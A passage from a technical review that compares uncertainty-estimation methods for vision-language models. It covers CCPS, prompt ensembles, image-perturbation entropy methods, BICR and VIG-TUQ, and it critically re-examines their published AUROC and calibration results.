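CCPS perturbs the final hidden state, after the model has already combined the image with the question. The perturbed state passes only through the output matrix, so CCPS can't test whether a different image would have changed the answer. It measures how stable the answer's wording is under perturbation, so a confident misreading of the image or a guess from the language prior can look as reliable as a correct answer.

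This can't fully explain the results, because SAPLMA and P(IK) did much better than CCPS even though they also read the final layer after the image and text have merged, and neither compares the real picture with a different one. The information CCPS keeps from the hidden state may matter more than the timing of the measurement.

Firm wording can also be a useful signal on images, since token entropy ranked short answers well in Seifi and colleagues' benchmark. Confident misreadings would weaken such a score but wouldn't normally make it worse than chance. The late push could therefore explain a modest AUROC like Gemma's, but it is a poor explanation for Qwen3-VL's 0.449.

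### What else changed besides the image?

The training data changed along with the input. For the text experiments, the researchers trained CCPS on questions from sixteen public datasets covering science, common sense, reading and mathematics. They trained one classifier for multiple choice and another for open-ended answers, and tested each on its own format. In VLCB, a single open-ended classifier was trained on GQA's everyday scenes and then tested on yes-or-no answers, option letters, financial figures and long descriptions. Both used a similar number of training examples, about 18,500 for text and 20,000 for images, so the main difference is variety.

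Held-out GQA questions are the best test of this explanation because they resemble the training data. If CCPS also ranks those answers badly, the change of domain can't be the whole cause. On Qwen3-VL, the totals suggest that the worst errors are outside GQA. The model gets 69% of the GQA questions right, so even if CCPS gave every answer a score of 0, the gap between score and accuracy would be only 0.69, which is less than the totals require. A subset of GQA, such as its yes-or-no questions, could still have larger gaps.

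SAPLMA is a partial control because it was trained on the same GQA questions and also kept its published design. Its AUROC on Qwen3-VL was still 0.74, so the narrow training set was not enough by itself to make a probe fail, though it may have hurt CCPS more than SAPLMA.

Answer length could be another cause. GQA's reference answers are single words, but the classifier learns from the models' own replies, and only Qwen3-VL usually replied with one word. Its replies gave the convolutional layers almost no sequence to scan. InternVL3.5's training answers were about 30 words long. Most tokens in such a long answer are grammar or repetition, and a classifier that keeps the strongest response from any token can easily pick up the wrong one. CCPS did worst on these two models and better on the three with mid-length answers, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

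Tuning may also have put CCPS at a disadvantage. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tuned P(IK) for each model but kept CCPS's published settings, including the maximum distance of 20. The same distance can have different effects in different models. In the example with "red" and "orange", halving the distance between the two output vectors moves the flip from 11 to 22, beyond the last step. The flip distance stops separating firm answers from doubtful ones if a model's vectors are so close together that even many doubtful answers never flip, or so far apart that nearly every answer flips at the first step.

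The original paper says that the distance and number of steps may need retuning for different models or tasks, but the same settings worked on all four language models in the text experiments. The researchers changed one part of the training in VLCB, giving right and wrong answers equal total weight. This tends to lower the scores for a model that is mostly right, but it should have little effect on their order. The researchers used the same weighting for the other trained probes.

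Another possible cause is the language model inside each system. CCPS scored lowest on the two systems built on Qwen3. The text experiments tested its predecessor, Qwen2.5, but not Qwen3 itself. Prompt ensembles, which also rely on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, scored lowest on the same two systems. The cause may be something about Qwen3's output probabilities or about how these two systems phrase their answers. If so, CCPS might also fail on Qwen3 without images.

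VLCB has no text-only control that could test this. If CCPS scored poorly on Qwen3-8B with text questions, the language model or the settings would be the likely cause. If its score dropped only when Qwen3-VL-8B received the same questions as images, that would be evidence against using the method on images.

### One research group

Khanmohammadi led both the CCPS paper and the VLCB paper, with several of the same co-authors. The group is therefore less likely to have misunderstood the method, and it had no obvious reason to make its own earlier method look bad. But the success on text and the failure on images both depend on one group's code and choices. The main text of the VLCB paper does not explain why CCPS's scores were so low or so uneven.

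The group's other work doesn't answer the question. Its 2026 study of small image changes included CCPS, but the median AUROC over seven scores doesn't show how well CCPS did. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) considered methods like CCPS impractical for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, because perturbing every token takes too much computation. Their benchmark therefore provides no second text result for CCPS.

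Two simple experiments on the VLCB data would help distinguish between the explanations. The first would set the maximum distance separately for each model, for example so that about half of its training answers flip. The second would train the same classifier with and without the shifted measurements and compare the results within each dataset. If both versions do equally well, the weakness probably lies in the output probabilities, and a better-chosen perturbation would not help.

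## Does changing the question or the image reveal uncertainty?

Some methods reword the question or alter the image and have the model answer again, which CCPS does not do. The vision encoder processes the altered image, so altering the image could reveal a misreading that CCPS cannot detect.

Sampling already makes a model's answers vary, so changing the input is worthwhile only if it reveals errors that repeated sampling on the same input would miss. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether it does.

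### Rewording the question

Prompt ensembles come from robotics. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn a camera image and an instruction into a robot's movements. The wording of an instruction such as "grab the mug" can change such a model's confidence. Their method produces n rewordings, records the confidence c<sub>i</sub> with each one, and averages them:

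$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The robot still acts on the original instruction. The average smooths out the effect of word choice but doesn't show how large that effect was. Confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have the same average as three confidences of 0.7.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues included prompt ensembles in VLCB, with these results over the pooled test questions:

| Model | AUROC | ECE |
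|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.735 | 0.163 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.685 | 0.128 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.618 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.529 | 0.198 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.434 | 0.167 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.185 |

On average, prompt ensembles ranked answers slightly better than P(True) but worse than Self-Probing, which needs only one extra reply. Even the best result, on DeepSeek-VL2, is no higher than the score of about 0.75 that an estimator would get by assigning each answer its dataset's average accuracy. The benchmark has no matching score from the original wording alone, so its results can't show whether rewording made the confidence score better or worse.

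In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) reworded the question and checked whether the model still gave its original answer. This method needs only text output, so it also works on closed models.

Huy and colleagues compared Khan and Fu's rewording method with SelfCheckGPT, a text method that checks the original answer against further samples for the same question. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require common sense or outside knowledge, Khan and Fu's method and the better of two versions of SelfCheckGPT both had an AUROC of 0.70, averaged over five models. On OKVQA, a similar dataset, rewording scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on each of three models. Any benefit from rewording therefore seems small, although the two methods may also measure agreement differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

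### Changing the question and the image together

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, changed both inputs at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Blur the image several times, using a larger radius each time.
2. Have a text-only language model reword the question the same number of times, at a higher temperature each time, so that the wording varies more.
3. Pair the lightest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest, and get an answer to each pair.
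4. Compute the semantic entropy of the answers.

The method assumes that none of these changes affects the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues compare the model to a nearsighted person, who is probably sure what an object is if it looks the same with and without glasses.

The comparison works for large objects, but blur can erase small print. Suppose a model reads a house number correctly in the five clearest of ten versions, then gives a different wrong number for each of the other five. The entropy is 1.50. A model that gives each of two answers five times on clear pictures has an entropy of only 0.69. The correct reading of the original picture gets the higher uncertainty because the blurrier versions no longer contain the answer. The score could still work fairly well over a whole dataset, since models probably make more mistakes on small details.

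Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on ScienceQA, MMMU, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench and reported clear improvements over earlier methods. They counted how many answers each method correctly classified as hallucinated or not at a chosen threshold. That count doesn't show whether the methods got better at ranking answers by uncertainty.

### Comparing the original image with an altered one

Vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE) compares a model's answers about an original image with its answers about a distorted copy. Liao and colleagues devised it in 2025 for questions about medical images, and *UniVRSE* (2025), a later version of their paper, describes the steps. The method groups the answers for each image by meaning, which gives one distribution per image. It then contrasts the two distributions to produce a third, in which the image has more influence. The score is the entropy of this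 third distribution.

All this sampling takes a lot of compute. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) reports that VASE needs more than 20 generated answers, while the rival method it proposes needs three model runs.

*Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty*, a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, removes the part of the image relevant to the question and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. A large change suggests that the model was using that part of the image, so the answer is suspect if the probabilities stay almost the same. VL-Uncertainty does the reverse and treats changing answers as a sign of doubt.

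The workshop paper tested four models on an adversarial version of OKVQA. The method could match existing methods based on output probabilities, even when it compared only the first token of the answer, but it did not always beat them.

This method would rate a correct guess from the language prior as unreliable, because the guess doesn't depend on the picture. It can also rate a misreading as reliable. For example, if a model calls a bag a "pouch", hiding the bag will probably change its answer, which the method takes as a sign of reliability.

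Changes to an image must preserve the visual evidence when testing whether the model's answer is stable, and remove it when testing whether the model uses that evidence. Strong blur may preserve some of the evidence and remove the rest, which makes a change in the answer hard to interpret.

### Changing only the image

Visual Semantic Entropy, the method that Huy and colleagues propose, keeps the question fixed. It adds random noise to make ten copies of the image, samples one answer for each copy at a temperature of 1, and groups the answers by meaning. From each group it selects a prototype, the answer closest in meaning to the others. With w<sub>k</sub> for a group's share of the answers, p<sub>k</sub> for its prototype and d for the distance in meaning between two prototypes, the uncertainty is

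$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

Suppose the ten answers split into groups of six, three and one. If the distance between every pair of prototypes is 1, the score is 0.54. If the two largest groups are closer in meaning, with prototypes 0.3 apart, the score falls to 0.29. Semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases because it ignores how far apart the meanings are. Differences in wording within a group don't affect either score.

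Every copy of the image gets the same small amount of noise. Huy and colleagues argue that stronger changes, like the later steps in VL-Uncertainty, no longer test the model's uncertainty about the user's image. Mixing mild and strong changes also gives them equal weight in the final score.

### Do the answers follow the wording or the picture?

Huy and colleagues kept the question fixed because of an experiment on VILP, the dataset of misleading or ambiguous pictures. For each item they made L rewordings of the question and M altered copies of the image, then got an answer for every combination. They grouped the L × M answers by meaning and calculated two measures for each group c:

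$$P_T(c) = \frac{\max_l n_c(l)}{n_c}, \qquad P_I(c) = \frac{\max_m n_c(m)}{n_c}$$

Here n<sub>c</sub> is the number of answers in the group, n<sub>c</sub>(l) is the number that came from rewording l, and n<sub>c</sub>(m) is the number from image copy m. Text purity P<sub>T</sub> is the largest share of the group's answers that came from any one rewording, and image purity P<sub>I</sub> is the largest share from any one image copy. The researchers averaged both over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

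In a grid of four rewordings and four image copies, two rewordings might always lead to "bag" and the other two to "pouch", whichever copy the model receives. Each group then has eight answers, four from each of its two rewordings and two from each image copy, so text purity is 50% and image purity is 25%. If the answer depended only on the image copy in the same way, text purity would be 25% and image purity 50%.

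| Model | Text purity | Image purity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 37.4% | 34.6% |

Answers depended more on the question's wording than on the image for all four models, though the difference was small for Gemma 3. So when a method changes both, much of the variation in the answers may reflect sensitivity to wording. VL-Uncertainty can't separate the two effects, because it pairs each blurred image with only one rewording.

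The purity figures are not shares of the total variation, because a group with a single answer has a purity of 100% on both measures, and a group that covers the whole grid has a text purity of 1/L and an image purity of 1/M. The useful figure is the gap between text and image purity, but the comparison is fair only if the grid has as many rewordings as image copies. With four rewordings and eight copies, text purity would be 25% and image purity 12.5% even if every answer were the same.

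The gap also depends on how strong the changes are. In a related test on A-OKVQA, Huy and colleagues made eight rewordings and eight noisy copies for each item and measured how far each change moved a combined numerical representation of the question and image. The average distance was 0.056 for rewording and 0.012 for noise. If the grid used similarly mild noise, a stronger change to the image might have narrowed or reversed the gap in purity.

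Variation caused by wording can still be useful, since rewording a question may be more likely to change a model's answer when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Purity shows where the variation comes from, but testing whether the variation predicts mistakes requires a measure such as AUROC.

### Do these methods beat repeated sampling?

Changing both inputs had no overall advantage in either study. In the results of Huy and colleagues on A-OKVQA, VL-Uncertainty and ordinary semantic entropy both had an average AUROC of 0.715 over five models. On OKVQA, VL-Uncertainty averaged 0.715 over four models and semantic entropy 0.734. Seifi and colleagues also found a tie, averaged over their twelve models:

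| Method | Samples | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VASE | 5 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 10 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy | 10 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

VASE outperformed semantic entropy when both used five samples. But VASE needs answers to two versions of the image. If the researchers drew five answers for each version, VASE used ten in all and only matched semantic entropy with ten. They report six model runs for VASE, which suggests a smaller total, so its advantage could be real. They tested it on general benchmarks, although its developers designed it for medical images.

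The two studies disagree about changing the image alone. In a test on part of their data, Seifi and colleagues added one change at a time to semantic entropy. AUROC was 0.67 both with no change and with blurred images, and 0.66 with reworded questions. Coverage at 20% risk fell from 0.19 to 0.18 with blur and to 0.15 with rewording.

Huy and colleagues found a benefit from image noise on A-OKVQA:

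| Model | Semantic entropy | With image noise | Prototype score, no noise | Prototype score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.798 |

The last column shows the full Visual Semantic Entropy method. Most of its advantage over ordinary semantic entropy comes from the noise, since the prototype score without noise improved AUROC by only about 0.01.

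The paper reports gains from image noise of up to 9.5 percentage points, but that figure is doubtful because the starting values behind it don't match the paper's main results. It comes from applying noise to another method, semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE), which uses the distances between pairs of answers. The main results list SNNE's AUROC as 0.744 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.700 for Gemma 3 and 0.651 for LLaVA-NeXT. The comparison with noise starts from 0.700 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.651 for Gemma 3, as if someone had copied each number from the next column. Measured from the main results, noise improved SNNE by 4.6 percentage points on Gemma 3 and worsened it by 2.4 on Qwen2.5-VL.

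The gains for semantic entropy, between 0.041 and 0.059, are a better estimate of how much noise helps on A-OKVQA. With 1,145 questions, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so gains of this size on three models are probably not just due to chance.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The number of samples is unlikely to be the reason. Huy and colleagues used ten samples, and so did Seifi and colleagues in their main comparison of VL-Uncertainty with semantic entropy. More samples helped in both studies, though the gains became smaller. Huy and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 15.

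The strength of the image change is a more likely explanation. Seifi and colleagues used blur radii between 0.6 and 1.4, presumably in pixels. Huy and colleagues, when they tried blur in place of noise, used a radius of 1% of the image size, which is 10 pixels on an image 1,000 pixels wide. This stronger blur raised the AUROC of their prototype score by about 0.04 on both Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The weaker blur may have been too faint to change the information the models extracted from the image.

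The benefit can also depend on the kind of change and the model. Small rotations, shifts and changes of scale improved the prototype score by 0.048 on Qwen2.5-VL but didn't help on Gemma 3. Changes to color and brightness added 0.053 and 0.009.

The choice of dataset also has a large effect. This table compares ordinary semantic entropy with the full Visual Semantic Entropy method, so the gains include a small contribution from the prototypes. The VLMs are Biased dataset contains misleading pictures that encourage a model to answer from memory.

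| Dataset | Questions | Qwen2.5-VL, semantic entropy | Qwen2.5-VL, full method | Gemma 3, semantic entropy | Gemma 3, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 1,145 | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| OKVQA | 5,046 | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.722 | 0.778 |
| VILP | 900 | 0.535 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs are Biased | 458 | 0.728 | 0.826 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

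On OKVQA, by far the largest dataset, the gain was only about 0.01 on these two models and 0.01 on Qwen3-VL, but 0.06 on LLaVA-NeXT. The gains on A-OKVQA were several times as large, which is surprising because its questions are similar. The OKVQA results are close to those of Seifi and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit.

The benefit also varies by model. On VILP, the method improved AUROC by 0.115 on Qwen2.5-VL but by only 0.005 on Gemma 3. Ding and colleagues found that image noise helped mainly on Qwen2.5-VL, which often repeats its wrong answers. On A-OKVQA, the gain on InternVL3.5 was 0.017. Half of the twelve models in the study by Seifi and colleagues belong to the InternVL family, so a benefit on other models could be missed in the average.

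Together, the results suggest that image noise helps reveal uncertainty when a model repeatedly misreads the image in the same way and the noise is strong enough to disrupt that misreading. Noise should help less when the model reads the image correctly but lacks the knowledge to answer.

### Is it better to change the image or compare the answers differently?

Kernel language entropy improves on semantic entropy by comparing the answers more finely, without changing the input. Seifi and colleagues tested it on MM-Vet, and Huy and colleagues used the same benchmark to test Visual Semantic Entropy, which alters the image. Their results for semantic entropy nearly match, so the two methods can be roughly compared. Kernel language entropy was 0.10 ahead of semantic entropy, and Visual Semantic Entropy was about 0.06 ahead. The models and perhaps the prompts differed, and MM-Vet has only 218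 questions, but comparing the answers more finely may have helped at least as much as altering the image.

Huy and colleagues tested Visual Semantic Entropy and kernel language entropy on the same five models on A-OKVQA, and Visual Semantic Entropy did better on all five. The difference ranged from 0.01 on Qwen2.5-VL to 0.18 on LLaVA-NeXT, where kernel language entropy was barely better than guessing. Neither study applied kernel language entropy to answers from altered images, a test that would show whether combining the two improvements helps more than either alone.

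### What does the noise detect?

If image noise reveals doubt about what the picture shows, it should work best when added to the objects that matter to the question. Huy and colleagues tested this on A-OKVQA, using SAM3, a model that outlines objects in pictures, to find the objects mentioned in the questions and answers. AUROC was 0.791 when they added noise only to those objects, 0.752 when they added it only outside them, and 0.783 when they added it to the whole image.

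Huy and colleagues conclude that their score reflects ambiguity in the picture rather than instability caused by the noise. The higher AUROC for noise on the relevant objects supports this. However, the test may have used Qwen2.5-VL, since the whole-image figure matches their result for that model, which had an AUROC of 0.711 without noise. If so, noise that never touched the relevant objects still produced about half of the gain. The background may contain useful context, but some of the gain could also come from general instability on hard questions.

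The results with stronger noise also suggest that the score measures more than doubt about small details. Huy and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to 500, and AUROC fell only slightly at the higher levels. On the usual 0-to-255 color scale, a standard deviation of 500 would push most color values to their minimum or maximum, so the score wouldn't depend only on small changes to the image. The best result came at 20, the lowest level tested, so weaker noise might do better.

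Changing the image can also increase the computation needed for sampling. Visual Semantic Entropy generates the same number of answers as semantic entropy with ten samples, but it has to run every noisy copy of the image through the vision encoder. Semantic entropy can encode the original image once and reuse the result. The extra computation matters most for one-word answers, where most of the computation goes to processing the image and the question.

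## Do estimators built to use the image do better?

Altering the image each time a model answers takes extra computation. Three methods from 2026 use the image in other ways. BICR trains a probe in advance on answers given with and without the image, VIG-TUQ uses the image to identify which words of an answer matter most, and FUSE adds a measure of how ambiguous the image and question are.

They all add a new signal, because recalibrating an existing score doesn't change how it ranks the answers. Suppose a model calls two bananas yellow with a confidence of 0.9 each, and one of them is green. No single correction can separate the two answers. That takes information the score lacks, such as how strongly each picture supports the answer. (Fitting a separate correction for each type of question can change the order between types, but not within one.)

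### How BICR works

BICR, short for Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking, uses the same kind of probe as P(IK), which reads the activation at the end of the prompt. Khanmohammadi and colleagues train it in four steps:

1. Run the vision-language model on each training question with its real image and save the activation.
2. Run it again with a solid black image of the same size and save that activation too.
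3. Pass both activations through one shared probe, which gives a confidence p<sup>real</sup> and a confidence p<sup>black</sup>.
4. Adjust the probe to reduce a loss with three parts. The vision-language model itself doesn't change.

With y<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 if not, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bce}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{brier}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}$$

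The first part is cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier. The second is the Brier score. Both use only the real image. The third part, the ranking term, compares the two confidences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \,\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (p_i^{\mathrm{real}} - p_i^{\mathrm{black}})\bigr)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

It penalizes the probe unless its confidence with the real image exceeds its confidence with the black one by at least γ. If γ is 0.1 and the probe gives 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the black one, the penalty is 0.05. If its confidence with the black image falls to 0.60, the penalty is zero. An automatic search chose the weights β and λ and the margin γ for each model. The average margin was between 0.09 and 0.17.

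The ranking term applies only to questions that the model answered correctly. The researchers reason that a correct answer based on the image deserves more confidence when the model is given the image. For a wrong answer, they see no reason why confidence should be higher with the image or without it.

At inference, BICR needs only the real image and one pass over the prompt, so it takes no more compute than P(IK) and can flag a question before the model answers. VL-Calibration also compares the image with a degraded version during training, but it retrains the vision-language model.

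Because it uses a single pass, BICR also never checks whether a black image would change the model's response to a user's question. It relies on patterns learned in training, which might be unrelated to grounding. For example, a probe could satisfy the ranking term by recognising black images and giving them all low scores. Its scores would then not indicate whether a particular answer used its picture.

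### How much does the ranking term add?

BICR had the best averages in VLCB, with an AUROC of 0.786 and an ECE of 0.071, compared with 0.766 and 0.093 for P(IK). BICR also had the highest AUROC on each of the five models, though its lead over the next best method was only about 0.005 on Qwen3-VL and Gemma.

P(IK) is a close comparison for BICR because Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave both methods the same choice of network sizes and number of tuning trials. In this comparison, BICR's extra training raised AUROC by about 0.021. But removing the ranking term from BICR lowered its AUROC by 0.033, which suggests a larger benefit.

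The two figures should nearly agree. With both the ranking term and the Brier term removed, BICR trains the same kind of probe as P(IK), on the same activations, with the same loss. The AUROC values for each model show where they diverge:

| Model | BICR | Without ranking term | Cross-entropy only | P(IK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.789 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.773 |
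| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.764 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.738 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.811 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.766 | 0.753 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| Average | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.766 |

The stripped-down BICR matches P(IK) almost exactly on three models. Nearly four-fifths of the total gap comes from LLaVA-NeXT, where P(IK) is 0.05 ahead.

Tuning is the most likely reason. The researchers say they removed a term and kept everything else unchanged. If that includes the network size and learning rate, the stripped-down version was trained with settings chosen for a different loss, while P(IK) used settings chosen for its own. P(IK)'s results on LLaVA-NeXT also varied a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.024, so small choices may matter more on that model.

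The better estimate of the gain from replacing P(IK) is therefore 0.021, because the larger figure includes about 0.012 that a well-tuned P(IK) already provides. Even 0.021 may include some benefit from the Brier term, since removing that term alone made the result 0.006 worse.

P(IK), a method developed for text and retrained on activations from image questions, achieves about 93% of BICR's gain in AUROC over random guessing (0.5).

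Pooling the datasets inflates both scores. BICR scores 0.06 higher on DeepSeek-VL2 and only 0.02 higher on LLaVA-NeXT than a baseline that rates each answer by its dataset's average accuracy. Within datasets, BICR's ranking advantage was consistent on GQA and POPE but less consistent on the medical, exam and financial questions.

The ranking term reduced overconfidence. Among answers that the probe scored between 70% and 80%, 72% were correct with the term and 64% without it. The term also lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 49% to 42%, although it acts directly only on correct ones. Its effect on ECE varied, and on Qwen3-VL it raised ECE from 0.049 to 0.089.

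### Does the blank image have to be black?

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also retrained BICR on Qwen3-VL with four other replacements for the image. AUROC was 0.801 with a black image, 0.722 with the original image's pixels shuffled, 0.704 with random noise, 0.701 with heavy blur and 0.678 with a white image. They conclude that a blank image should contain as little information as possible and black works best.

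There are two reasons to doubt this comparison. First, all four alternatives scored below the 0.772 obtained without the ranking term. The tuning could reduce that term's weight to 0.01, so even a useless blank image should have lowered the score only slightly. Second, white is also a uniform image, so its drop of almost 0.1 is hard to explain by color alone.

The other published figures for the alternatives are also inconsistent. With white images, the probe judged 69% of answers correctly and had an F1 score of 0.37. F1 is high when a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. At this accuracy, an F1 of 0.37 means that true positives made up only 9% of all answers. If the positive cases are correct answers, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the probe would have wrongly rejected about 60% of all answers, because 69% of Qwen3-VL's answers are correct. But its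 total error rate was 31%.

The figures do fit if wrong answers were treated as the positive cases. If someone swapped the labels only when calculating F1, the AUROC values could still be right. If the swap also affected training, the ranking term would have applied to wrong answers instead of right ones, which could explain the poor results. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that the blank image must be black.

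### Answers that stay the same with another picture

If BICR detects answers that ignore the image, it should help most with those answers. To find them, the researchers swapped each image for a random photograph and checked whether the first token of the answer changed. The token stayed the same for 30% of questions on Gemma and 63% on DeepSeek-VL2.

On these answers, BICR had a significantly better Brier score than the other methods in 31 of 35 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on Gemma. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that BICR's calibration advantage is concentrated in these answers.

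The comparison with P(IK) doesn't support that conclusion, since it shows no sign of a larger benefit in this group. BICR's Brier score was better than P(IK)'s by 0.010 on average, the same as over the whole benchmark. Its AUROC lead was 0.016, slightly smaller than the overall 0.021. Comparisons with the whole benchmark are approximate because the researchers averaged the scores from five training runs before testing this group.

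The group can also include answers for which the model used the image. If the question is "Is there a dog in the picture?", a model can look carefully at two photographs without dogs and answer "no" both times. A long answer may begin with "The" whatever the picture shows. Qwen3-VL was right on 74% of the answers in this group and 66% of the rest, so an estimator should not lower the confidence scores of all the answers in the group.

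A narrower test used the group's wrong answers whose first token had a probability above 0.8. BICR's average confidence in them over the five models was 0.52, compared with 0.65 for P(IK). But BICR was also less confident than P(IK) in the group as a whole, at 0.65 compared with 0.74, so about three-quarters of the reduction on the confident errors applied to the group generally. Only the remaining reduction of 0.03 suggests that BICR can pick out confident errors.

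Another test compared BICR with visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which changes the model's answers by contrasting its next-token probabilities for the original image and a noisy copy. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 1,175 of the 9,000 POPE questions wrong. VCD changed 34% of those wrong answers, but it also made 761 right answers wrong. With its threshold set to flag 10% of the right answers (about 780), BICR flagged 37% of the wrong ones, so the two methods were about equally selective. BICR's practical advantage is that it leaves the answer unchanged, so a person can still check it.

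### Weighting words by how much they depend on the image

VIG-TUQ needs no trained probe. To develop it, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, 2026) first compared models' activations on OKVQA with and without the image. The activations differed more when the answer was correct and confident than when it was wrong or uncertain. The researchers inferred that words that depend on the image carry more information about whether an answer is right.

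Their method keeps the token entropy H<sub>t</sub> of each word but no longer counts every word equally. It measures dependence on the image in two ways. The first, d<sub>t</sub>, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with the image and without it. The second, a<sub>t</sub>, is the share of attention that goes to the visual tokens in one chosen layer, averaged over its attention heads. For an answer of T tokens, the uncertainty is

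$$u = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\alpha_1 \frac{d_t}{\sum_j d_j} + \alpha_2 \frac{a_t}{\sum_j a_j}\right) H_t$$

Suppose a model answers "a green banana", with one token for each word and entropies of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.37. If the divergences are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05, the weights of the first kind are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the weighted average is 0.74, because "green", the most uncertain word, gets most of the weight.

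A drawback of dividing by the totals is that the weights add up to the same amount for every answer, however much the answer depends on the image. If the answer is a single token, its weight is fixed, so VIG-TUQ ranks one-token answers exactly as token entropy does. Hoche and colleagues motivate VIG-TUQ with a picture of a blue orange that a model confidently calls "orange", but the method would still give that answer a low uncertainty because its entropy is low.

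VAUQ, another 2026 method, measures how much the image lowers the model's predictive uncertainty. This score could flag the blue orange, since the model's uncertainty would be just as low without the image. But it would be weak at catching confident misreadings, where the image lowers the model's uncertainty but leads it to the wrong answer.

Hoche and colleagues tested seven models on OKVQA, VizWiz, AdVQA (questions written to be hard for models) and VQA-RAD (questions about radiology images). The table shows AUROC averaged over the models, with the average time to answer and score a question.

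| Dataset | Token entropy | VIG-TUQ | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 0.627 | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| VizWiz | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.649 | 0.682 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.642 | 0.684 | 0.652 | 0.656 |
| AdVQA | 0.612 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.646 |
| Seconds per question | 1.01 | 1.37 | 4.69 | 5.68 |

VIG-TUQ improved on token entropy by 0.019 to 0.042. Kernel language entropy, a text method, did better than VIG-TUQ on three of the four datasets. VIG-TUQ led on the fourth, VQA-RAD, but that lead is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.027. VIG-TUQ's main advantage over kernel language entropy is that it takes about a quarter of the time.

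Most of the gain came from attention. Used alone, the attention weights raised the average AUROC by 0.023, while the comparison with and without the image raised it by only 0.001. This is surprising because removing the image tests more directly whether a word depends on it, and attention can be a poor guide to what influences an answer. The attention weights may help for another reason, such as giving less weight to words that serve only grammar. The comparison with and without the image helped on some models, raising AUROC from 0.632 to 0.652 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it lowered AUROC from 0.629 to 0.600 on the older IDEFICS-9B.

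The researchers tuned the two weights and the choice of layer for each combination of model and dataset. When they used the same settings across all datasets for each model, the average gain over token entropy fell from 0.029 to 0.023. The method therefore still beats token entropy on average without separate tuning for each dataset, although an operator needs some graded answers to choose the settings.

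### Adding a measure of ambiguity in the input

*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) combines uncertainty from the input, such as a vague question or an unclear picture, with uncertainty in the model, which shows up as variation among its sampled answers.

The first part uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which also serves as LLaVA's vision encoder. CLIP turns each picture or text into a point but doesn't indicate how precise that point is. The researchers trained an add-on that replaces the point with a probability distribution. A wide distribution for the picture or the question is supposed to mean that input is ambiguous. They convert the width into an initial uncertainty estimate m<sub>0</sub>, with variance σ<sub>0</sub>².

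For the second part, they sample n answers and take the model's final activation for each. They use the logarithm of a determinant to measure how much space these activations span. For two activations of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². This is 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 0.99 when c is 0.1, so more varied answers give a higher value. Answers with low token probabilities count for more.

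If e is the uncertainty estimated from the answers and τ²/n² its variance, the combined estimate is an average weighted by precision:

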